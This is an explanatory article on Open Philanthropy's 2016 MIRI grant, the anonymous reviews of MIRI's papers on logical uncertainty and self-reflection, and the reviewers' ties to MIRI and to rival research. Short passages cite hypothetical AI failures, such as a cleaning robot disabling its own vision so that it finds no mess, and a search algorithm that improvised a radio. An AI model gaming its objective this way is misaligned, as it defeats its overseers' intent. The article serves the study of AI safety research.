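# Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI and its anonymous technical reviews

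## Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the research under review

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Full support would have cost about $1.5 million a year. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy had outside academics and its own technical advisors review a handful of MIRI's recent results. It wrote that it made the grant despite "strong reservations" about the research, and published its reasoning and most of the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed. In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative", and its executive director, Nate Soares, posted a reply to the reviewers' comments.

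### The two organisations in 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. As early as 2001, its staff were writing at length about what the field now calls alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Very few others paid attention to the problem then. For years the staff mostly explained it to others by writing for the public, trying to persuade intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit conference. Open Philanthropy gives them credit for this work.

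The institute took its present name in January 2013, and MIRI (2013) said the name reflected "our shifting priorities toward more technical research". Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, explained the shift at a meeting that October, and MIRI (2014) released an edited transcript. He thought nobody else would do the technical work. He also expected that only people trying to design safe systems could answer some strategic questions, and he had noticed that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers and more interest from academics. Other groups had also by then taken over the community-building and the training in rational thinking that MIRI had previously done.

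In the autumn of 2016 MIRI had seven technical research staff, seven research contractors and a budget for the year of about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 in 2014. Only $167,000 of its roughly $1.6 million revenue in 2015 came from grants. Donors supplied the rest, so a professional funder's public verdict would matter to MIRI for much more than the grant money.

Open Philanthropy was younger and far richer than MIRI. It was a joint project of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

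In 2016 Open Philanthropy was new to funding work on AI risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recounts that Open Philanthropy's staff had looked into the subject earlier, paused when they heard of an upcoming conference on it, and resumed after attending. By the time of the MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy had supported the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the economist Robin Hanson and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Informal conversations with MIRI had helped to bring Open Philanthropy into the field.

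### The argument before the grant

In an early blog post, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged enormous risks and upsides in artificial intelligence but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director and later the head of Open Philanthropy, explained this judgment at length on the forum LessWrong.

Karnofsky had three objections to the institute's thinking. Its central idea at the time, "Friendliness", was that a superintelligent machine would maximise some measure of value, called a utility function, so people should work out a safe one beforehand. Karnofsky replied that such a machine would be extraordinarily dangerous even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof of its safety. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct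 them along the way.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to follow it. Advanced AI could likewise be a "tool" that reports its calculations, and it might help people solve the safety problem. His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required many specific things to happen together, including a sudden jump to general intelligence, so its theory would most likely turn out to be irrelevant.

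Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself in the post. He saw few impressive endorsements and little effort by the institute to test its abilities against objective standards, and he brought up a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it, though he thought it should have some funding. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, both published replies.

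Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who took part in the October 2013 meeting, were later among the four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. At the time of the meeting, Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. In MIRI's published summary of the disagreements (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt holds that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky wanted lawful probabilistic reasoning combined with a goal that people can inspect. He did not trust a guarantee based on past good behaviour, because a system that has become superintelligent operates in conditions that no earlier test covered. He argued that ten thousand successes in simulation tell you little about a first run in a different setting.

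They also disagreed about how much work MIRI had to do on a problem before academics could take it up. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, since researchers know how to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to at least half solve a problem before it could hand it to anyone.

By January 2014 the tone had changed. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records Yudkowsky asking how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he began funding work on dangers such as bioterrorism and AI. "Less than Good Ventures has," Karnofsky answered, adding that his side would probably do something. He still thought MIRI was far too confident about what anyone can foresee, and both men thought their whole disagreement might come from different expectations of how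 AI would develop. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) later released an edited version of an email exchange from the following weeks about how much weight a philanthropist should give to the far future.

A donor could not tell from any of this whether the mathematics was any good. Open Philanthropy attributed the difficulty to MIRI's working outside mainstream academia, on unusual priorities, with results that did not always fit an established subfield, so very few people had the background to judge them. The usual substitutes for expert judgement were also scarce. When a commenter under MIRI's 2016 fundraising post complained about the lack of publications and academic endorsements, the reply from MIRI's side was that independence let its researchers pursue problems that universities do not reward. That may well be right, but it gives an outsider little evidence for judging the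 work.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's main research agenda in 2016 was agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divides the work into three challenges: building a system that reliably pursues whatever goal its designers give it, making it tolerate their mistakes and accept correction, and specifying a goal worth pursuing.

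All five results that Open Philanthropy examined belonged to the reliability part of MIRI's research agenda, which MIRI calls highly reliable agent design (HRAD). HRAD seeks principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making, and it covers four topics. One is how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself. Another is decision theory. In a standard puzzle, a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Neither can influence the other, but both will make the same move, and ordinary causal reasoning does not account for this. The reviewers had to deal with the other two topics, logical uncertainty and reflection.

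### Logical uncertainty and coherence

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic already determines but that would take too much computation to work out. For example, someone who has never looked up the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give it a chance of about 1 in 10 of being a 7, even though the digit isn't random and a computer could find it.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why ordinary probability theory rules out a probability of 1 in 10. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, whenever A implies B, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the claim gets probability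 0.

The relevant laws are called coherence. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), one of the papers under review, gives the standard definition. Every theorem has probability 1, and if two statements provably cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The probabilities of a statement and its negation therefore always sum to 1.

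Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/10 to each of the ten values the digit could have. These probabilities add up to 1, but they are not coherent, because the correct statement of the digit's value is a theorem of arithmetic and coherence requires every theorem to have probability 1. Fully coherent probabilities therefore describe a reasoner who has had unlimited time to think. No program can compute them, and a reasoner who had them could not be uncertain about the output of any computation that eventually finishes.

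Requiring only that a program's probabilities approach coherence as it runs longer would be too weak a fix. A program could meet that requirement even if it assigned 99 percent probability to the claim about the digit, for no reason, until it had calculated the digit, and then dropped to 0. MIRI's researchers wanted a standard that applied before the calculation finished, and four of the five results dealt with this problem in some way.

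Soares and Fallenstein argue that the problem matters because a capable AI system would face it nearly all the time. Whenever such a system works out the consequences of a plan or the effect of running some software, they argue, it is estimating the answer to a question that logic has in principle already settled.

### Reflection

Reflection is a formal system's ability to reason about its own proofs, or about those of a system much like it. Suppose a program is designed to hand control to an improved version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The program has to prove this in general terms, because it cannot check every action the successor would take. If it could predict all of the successor's decisions, the successor would not be any smarter.

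A natural argument would be that the successor will act on truths, because it acts only on what it can prove, and it uses the same rules of proof as the original program, which prove only true things.

The difficulty is in proving that the rules prove only true things. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system with checkable rules and enough strength for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program that could prove that its rules prove only true things would also have proved them consistent, since an inconsistent system proves falsehoods such as 0 = 1. The original program therefore cannot prove this about a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It might be able to do so for a successor with weaker rules, but then each program in the line could prove less than the last, which is an unpromising way to reach superintelligence.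 MIRI calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Soares and Fallenstein anticipate the objection that the obstacle is just an artefact of the model, since a practical AI system would presumably weigh probabilities instead of searching for formal proofs. They answer that many of the same obstacles carry over to early systems of probabilistic logic, and that a cautious system might require something close to formal proof for a step as risky as rewriting itself. In the 2013 MIRI transcript, Steinhardt disputes the premise that AI researchers regard reflection as an important problem.

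### Why MIRI started with ideal reasoners

This work builds on two older constructions. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, predicts what comes next in a stream of data by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, uses predictions of this kind to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either one, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method for telling which of them will ever produce an answer. Theorists use them as exact descriptions of ideal learning.

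MIRI looked for the gaps in that picture. MIRI (2015) explained that it picked its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were far easier, for instance with vast computing power and a very simple goal. One example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. If a program received a score from outside, it could in principle search by brute force for the actions that raise it, which is roughly what AIXI does. But the amount of diamond in the universe does not arrive as a score, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller things, which nobody knew how to make a program do.

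MIRI's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search, and Deep Blue did not appear for another 46 years, but a person who knew only what Poe knew could not have begun writing a practical chess program. MIRI thought that people who hoped to build safe superintelligent machines were still in Poe's position.

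Chess is a convenient example because there the theory did come first. Soares and Fallenstein grant that practice has preceded theory in many other cases. They claim only that where mistakes can be fatal, certain theoretical insights have to come first, because testing will not catch everything. They cite an experiment in which a search algorithm, set to design an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified a signal from nearby computers. This would never have happened in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. One can accept all of this and still doubt, as Open Philanthropy's advisors did, that theorems about ideal reasoners would help with the systems engineers were building.

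By then MIRI had also begun some work on those systems. In May 2016 it announced a separate research programme on what to do if techniques like those of present-day machine learning lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human reasoning in all domains (MIRI, 2016). Half the team was to spend most of its time on eight problems. One of them concerned a classifier trained on pictures of tanks under cloudy skies and of empty scenes in sunshine. If shown a tank on a sunny day, the classifier should detect that its training does not settle the answer and ask a person. Open Philanthropy did not review this agenda thoroughly because very little work on it existed yet.

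## How the investigation was carried out

Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, did much of the assessment of MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy's published conclusions are mainly the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. They chose to judge the research by having people read individual papers in detail, so the first step was to pick the papers.

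### Choosing the results

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a limited form of reflection into software for checking mathematical proofs. The other four results were about logical uncertainty. Vadim Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors" (2015) was an unfinished draft. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, both from 2016, were complete. The second of these is about learning to make predictions when the answers arrive late. The last result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which MIRI had not yet written up.

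Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether another new researcher would be likely to contribute anything valuable. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisors reviewing the work. Both requests make sense for a funder deciding whether to pay for more hiring. But Open Philanthropy also drew a conclusion about MIRI's progress on agent foundations as a whole, and recent work by recent hires is weaker evidence for that.

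MIRI had a different list of results in mind from the five that Open Philanthropy reviewed. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reprints an email from before the reviews in which he says that he was counting *Inductive Coherence* and the online learning paper as a single result. He found neither very compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest method for respecting the logical relations between statements did not fit together with the simplest method for learning statistical patterns. Soares later described the original submission as MIRI's four most important results of 2015: this mismatch, the theorem-prover paper, Kosoy's draft, and a solution to what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Adding logical induction brings MIRI's list to five as well.

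### The grain of truth paper

In a repeated game where agents try to predict each other, each agent can start with a set of strategies the others might be following, give each strategy a probability, and update these probabilities as it watches the others play. According to a well-known theorem, if every agent gives some probability to what the others are actually doing (a "grain of truth") and plays its best response, the agents settle into an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

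*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One set of strategies contains all those that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about players using these strategies is also in the set. If you add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the set. A reasoner usually has to be more powerful than the things it reasons about, and two reasoners can't each be more powerful than the other.

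Their solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that second program also uses the oracle. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents a paradox when a program queries which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other one. The oracle answers that query with a coin flip, so the program outputs 0 and 1 half the time each, and neither answer is false.

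Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses they need. They also prove that agents in unknown environments converge to approximate equilibria if they explore by repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting on it. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but a program can approximate it as closely as you like if it runs long enough.

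Soares told Beckstead before the reviews that this paper would probably impress reviewers more than the theorem-prover paper or Kosoy's draft. He put the chance that an external reviewer would call it "good" at 40 percent or more, higher than for any paper that Open Philanthropy sent out. He later said only that it was excluded because it did not meet other criteria Open Philanthropy had. One possible reason is that Christiano, who did not write this paper, co-wrote the earlier one that first proved reflective oracles exist. Another is that the lead author, Jan Leike, worked at the Australian National University, so the paper would have been a poor test of MIRI's new hires. Neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy has confirmed either explanation.

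MIRI had few papers to choose from. Soares counted ten between January 2015 and March 2016 that bore directly on its technical agendas. He wrote that if he had been choosing only for technical impressiveness, he might have replaced the two 2016 papers with the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs. Researchers were still developing the reflective oracle approach in 2025, when *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* used it to construct, among other things, an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

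### Who reviewed what

Two of the four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy calls these the internal reviews. It also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

| Result | Topic | Status during the review | External reviewers | Internal reviewers | Reviews made public |
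|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Reflection | Published in conference proceedings | 1 | 2 | All three |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Logical uncertainty | Unpublished draft | 2 | 2 | None |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | Complete and public | 2 | 2 | Both external, one internal |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Logical uncertainty | Complete and public | 2 | 2 | Both external, one internal |
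| Logical induction | Logical uncertainty | Not written up; MIRI presented it in person | 0 | 2 (Dewey and Christiano) | None |

Open Philanthropy and Soares both count eight external reviewers, but the numbers for the individual papers add up to seven, and neither explains the difference.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five external and four internal. Based on the figures for each result, there were seventeen reviews in total, so a little over half are public. Open Philanthropy released all the external reviews of the three completed papers. Three of the four advisors let it publish their reviews of those papers anonymously.

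The theorem-prover paper had only one external reviewer because Open Philanthropy found it particularly difficult to find anyone with the right background. Both advisors who reviewed it wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, so the technical assessment comes largely from that one reviewer. No external reviewer saw the logical induction result, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the external reviews were being arranged, and there was no paper to send. MIRI considered this result more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy wrote that it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until it could review a finished paper.

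### "Optimal Predictors"

Kosoy's draft never became public in the form that the reviewers saw, but a paper with a very similar title and subject came out in August 2016. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a car that passes with the number plate 7614829. A friend bets you at 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that roughly 1 in 16 numbers of that size is prime, and you can see that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That raises the chance to a little over 20 percent, so you take the bet. (You lose: the number is 271 × 28,099.) Kosoy's theory says what makes such an estimate a good one for a reasoner with limited computing time. Let t(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is optimal if every other estimator Q that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time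 grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, satisfies

E[(P(x) − t(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − t(x))²] + ε,

where E is the average over questions drawn from a given distribution and ε becomes negligible as the questions get larger. In other words, no fast method has a noticeably smaller average squared error. Kosoy proves that these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under certain conditions they are calibrated, so that about 30 percent of the statements given a probability near 30 percent are true, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive possibilities add up as they should. For some versions of the definition an optimal estimator exists for every problem, if the algorithm may use a short hint that someone has worked out beforehand, though working out the hint may be expensive or even impossible for any computer.

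This approach differs from that of *Inductive Coherence*, which gives probabilities to all the statements of a formal logic. Kosoy doubts that a probability means much for a claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", since nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle, or whether it could be settled at all. Before the reviews, Soares had warned that the draft was unfinished and hard to read, but said the mathematics looked impressive. He expected most reviewers to give up on it and those who understood it to like it. Open Philanthropy reports only that the draft received "very mixed reviews".

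### Two sets of questions

Beckstead explained how the work would be divided in an email to Soares and Yudkowsky, which Soares reprints. The external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how significant they were for understanding "reasoning under deductive limitations", that is, reasoning by someone who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. He specifically excluded significance for reducing AI risk, which he left to the advisors. They would consider how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was good, and how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk.

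Open Philanthropy published its questionnaires along with the answers. It asked the external reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. The suggested answers ranged from a graduate student in the reviewer's department being able to make comparable progress in about a month to only a few people in the field being able to do so in six months. Open Philanthropy also asked who else was working on similar questions, whether the paper used the right earlier work, and whether others could understand the paper and build on it.

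Comments on novelty, technical quality and difficulty were optional for the advisors, and Open Philanthropy marked the part on significance "most important". In that part, Open Philanthropy asked them to identify the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI hoped to overcome and to say whether it was real. If it was, they had to say how much the paper did to address it and whether another approach was better suited. They then had to describe how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant to future machine learning systems. Finally, they had to say how promising the work seemed compared with other approaches to developing safe AI.

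This division let the professors comment on a proof without first forming a view about superintelligence. But the questions put to the advisors assumed that each paper was aimed at a particular obstacle, and Soares points out that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems by working back from imagined disasters. The advisor whose review of *Inductive Coherence* is public did not answer when asked how MIRI thought the paper's questions related to AI risk, and noted that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post about it really addressed safety. The advisor whose review of the online learning paper is public wrote that some of the answers were speculation about MIRI's reasons.

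The external reviews also had gaps. Open Philanthropy got no external estimate of how hard the result in *Inductive Coherence* would have been to get, because one reviewer left that question and four others unanswered, and the other said they could not judge it. The internal reviews were not fully independent, since one advisor added a substantial update after talking with other reviewers. In that conversation, the advisor learned of a reason for studying logical uncertainty that they had not appreciated before.

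### Predictions, Dewey's hundred hours and the meeting

Beckstead's email also asked Soares and Yudkowsky to predict the verdicts before anyone had seen them, and invited them to say so if they thought the exercise was a waste of time. Soares sent back modest forecasts. By his later account, the two sides then misunderstood each other. Open Philanthropy's staff took him to mean that the external reviews would be of little use but that the internal ones would still be informative. He had meant that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's output, and that the advisors would have to discuss the technical details with MIRI to see why it thought they mattered. MIRI was therefore surprised when the decision gave significant weight to the internal reviews, and Open Philanthropy had not expected that reaction.

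Open Philanthropy's account of the warning is closer to what Soares says he meant. It wrote that MIRI had expected neither group to be impressed, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, without much more back-and-forth than the reviewers had time for. If MIRI was right, a funder would learn almost nothing from unimpressed reviewers. Open Philanthropy went ahead with the reviews because it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI's staff and with other researchers concerned about AI safety.

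Dewey had many of those conversations. Separately from the paper reviews, he spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it was supposed to make advanced AI safer. Soares later took much of the blame for how these talks went. Early on, they focused on questions such as which specific failure an advanced AI system would exhibit if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer such questions directly, when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose its research this way. About halfway through, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and Soares discovered that Dewey had understood many of the ideas quite differently from how Soares thought he had explained them. He concluded that he should have asked Dewey to explain the ideas back to him much more often.

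When all the reviews were in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisors spent a day discussing the quality and relevance of MIRI's research. Beckstead also talked to MIRI about its management, staffing and budget. Good Ventures' grant record, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dates the award to August 2016, and MIRI (2016) announced it on September 6. Soares wrote his point-by-point reply only after the decision, so the people at the meeting had his predictions but not his answers to particular criticisms. MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's write-up before it was published. It gives only the main conclusions about agent foundations, and Open Philanthropy said it planned to add the detailed reasoning later.

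### How independent were the assessors?

Two of the people who assessed MIRI had close ties to it. Dewey had been a research associate there and had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, according to Karnofsky's May 2016 post on Open Philanthropy's case for funding work on AI risk. Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers. Open Philanthropy says that he had thought about the relevant topics for longer than its other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and it suggests that he may have understood the underlying problem better. That may be so, but a former collaborator might also be more optimistic out of sympathy. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy.

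The advisors also had reasons to favour a different kind of research. In June 2016, while Open Philanthropy was still considering the grant, all four of them published a paper together with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. Amodei and Olah were then at Google Brain, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that they considered ready for experiments with the machine learning of the day. They use a cleaning robot as the running example:

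- It might knock over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- It might switch off its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess.
- It has to learn which stray objects to throw away when it can only occasionally ask their owners.
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- It might carry habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

In their paper, Amodei and colleagues argue that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can make the discussion needlessly speculative. MIRI instead started with ideal reasoners that no computer could run. So when Open Philanthropy asked the advisors to compare MIRI's papers with other approaches to safe AI, the alternatives included the advisors' own newly published programme. Open Philanthropy had also endorsed that programme to some extent.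 On June 24 it added a link to the paper in Karnofsky's case for funding work on AI risk, and Amodei and colleagues thank Dewey, Beckstead and Karnofsky in the paper's acknowledgements.

It is hard to separate self-interest from honest opinion here. Researchers generally work on what they think is most useful, and Steinhardt and Amodei had already disagreed with MIRI in 2013, before they had a rival agenda to defend. The two camps were also connected. The same acknowledgements thank MIRI's Jessica Taylor, and MIRI's machine learning agenda addressed some of the same problems. Its example of a classifier whose training images show tanks only under cloudy skies involves much the same difficulty as the robot on the factory floor.

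The external reviewers had no obvious stake in either programme, but Open Philanthropy did not ask them which one would do more for safety. It put that question only to people who already worked on AI risk or advised a funder that did. In his May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky acknowledged a risk that its closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". He worried that they made AI risk look more important than it was, a bias that would, if anything, have helped MIRI.

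## The reviews of the theorem-prover paper

The theorem-prover paper was the only result under review that dealt with reflection, and it was partly engineering. Logicians had known of partial ways around Gödel's theorem for decades, but few people had implemented one in software. According to MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein thought that researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the practical difficulties lay.

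### A logic with a copy of itself inside

A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a formal proof as someone builds it. HOL is a family of theorem provers named after higher-order logic, which allows statements about numbers, functions, sets, and sets of sets. Everything in HOL has a type, such as "number" or "truth value", and each type stands for a non-empty collection of objects. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a member of this family, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*.

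The paper uses two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic that the prover runs. Inner HOL is a description of HOL written in outer HOL, and its formulas are just data. For instance, the expression "Suc x" in outer HOL means the number after x. In inner HOL, it is a small tree representing a constant named "Suc" applied to a variable named "x". In outer HOL, one can define what counts as a proof made of such trees and then prove general facts about those proofs.

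Kumar and other colleagues had already used HOL to prove that inner HOL is sound, meaning that anything provable in it is true in all its models. A model interprets each type as a set and each constant as a member of one of these sets, so that the axioms are true. Soundness alone is not enough for reflection, because it concerns trees and their possible interpretations, not the numbers and functions of outer HOL.

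Fallenstein and Kumar closed this gap by building a particular model that mirrors outer HOL, with a distinct element for each outer object. Their software works up from a formula's smallest parts to prove that the inner copy means the same thing in this model as the original does outside. MIRI reported that the most important unforeseen difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single definition serve many types. For example, a list can hold numbers or truth values, and the model has to distinguish the two kinds of list.

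The argument for reflection uses the mirror model. Suppose inner HOL proves the copy of some formula φ. By soundness, the copy is true in every model, including the mirror model. There the copy means the same as φ, so φ is true.

### Why the proof needs very large sets

The software will do this even for a false formula such as 0 = 1, and the result amounts to a proof that inner HOL is consistent. Inner HOL is the same logic as outer HOL, so by Gödel's second theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption to prove this. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which provides a collection large enough to hold the whole mirror model.

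A cardinal is the size of a set. You can't reach the smallest infinite cardinal, the size of the set of whole numbers, from below, because combining finitely many finite sets gives a finite set, and a finite set has only finitely many subsets. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is a larger infinite cardinal that can't be reached in either of these ways. If you combine fewer than that many sets, each smaller than it, the result is still smaller than it, and so is the collection of all subsets of a smaller set.

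No other way of building sets in set theory reaches this size, so a collection this large contains a complete universe of sets that obeys the usual axioms. Those axioms cannot prove that such a collection exists, again because of Gödel's theorem. A somewhat weaker assumption would be enough for HOL, but Fallenstein and Kumar chose this one because set theorists have studied it for a long time, which gives some confidence that their own description of set theory in HOL is correct.

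One inaccessible cardinal pays for one level of reflection. The inner proof can use only HOL's ordinary axioms, so it has no spare assumption with which to justify a third copy of HOL inside the second. More levels require more cardinals. Write I(n) for the assumption that there are n inaccessible cardinals nested inside one another. Fallenstein and Kumar's result is then:

If inner HOL proves "I(n) implies φ", then I(n + 1) implies φ.

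The reason is that, given n + 1 nested cardinals, the largest can serve as the universe of the mirror model. The other n lie inside it, so I(n) is true in the model. Anything inner HOL proves from I(n) is therefore also true in the model, and the mirror transfers it to outer HOL.

### An operating system that rewrites itself

Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. A simple design keeps the replacement mechanism fixed. The system installs an update only if it comes with a proof that it won't overwrite the file before the next replacement, and only if its replacement mechanism is identical to the current one or missing. The designers then have to show only once that the proof checker works and that its conclusions are true. However, nobody can ever improve the replacement mechanism, which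 includes the checker.

To allow changes to the mechanism too, the system must require a proof that covers both the update and anything the update might later install. Safe(t, v) means that version v, along with any versions it permits, behaves safely through t updates. The first version could assume that 100 inaccessible cardinals exist, the second 99, the third 98, and so on, but the version installed by the 100th update could assume none.

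Model polymorphism, an idea of Fallenstein's, replaces the fixed number with a variable. Every version follows the same rule, which is to install v only if inner HOL proves that

for every t, I(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Suppose we want the original system, v0, to stay safe through three updates, and we assume I(3). We first check directly that v0's own code never overwrites the file. When v0 installs v1, it has a proof of the formula above for v1. The reflection result uses one of our three cardinals to show that the proved formula is true for t = 2, which means v1 is safe through two updates. This requires any v2 that v1 installs to be safe through one update, and the proof about v1 establishes this by the same argument, with one cardinal fewer. At v3 we have no cardinals left beyond HOL's ordinary axioms, but we also have no updates left to cover, so we only need v3's own code never to overwrite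 the file.

Each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update, so the two numbers fall together. The argument works for any starting number. Since no particular number appears in the rule, v3 can apply the same rule as v0. The people who verify v0 do have to assume I(t) for every t. That follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption but one that set theorists also use.

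### The external review

Open Philanthropy published one external review of this paper, and it was enthusiastic. As far as the reviewer knew, the paper was the first to demonstrate that a general-purpose theorem prover could support a tower of self-reasoning of any height, in which programs check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on. Parts of the approach were older. John Harrison worked on verifying HOL in HOL in 2006, and in 2010 Bruno Barras used inaccessible cardinals to layer a logic in much the same way in another prover, Coq. The reviewer thought Fallenstein and Kumar's new contributions were seeing the possible connection with self-updating software and building the first working machinery for such towers.

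The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start a project like this immediately, because it takes both advanced knowledge of logic and skill in writing software. For someone with that background, the programming probably wouldn't be a huge task, and the reviewer guessed that the project had taken two people less than a year of combined work. Given that guess, the figure of 20 mostly reflects how few researchers worked in this area, rather than how hard the work was. The reviewer thought universities could have trained several more each year if they had not favoured more fashionable subjects.

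The praise was also hard for Open Philanthropy to interpret, since it wanted to know what another MIRI researcher might achieve. Kumar was a doctoral student at Cambridge with an associate position at MIRI, and Soares wrote that MIRI had picked the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover.

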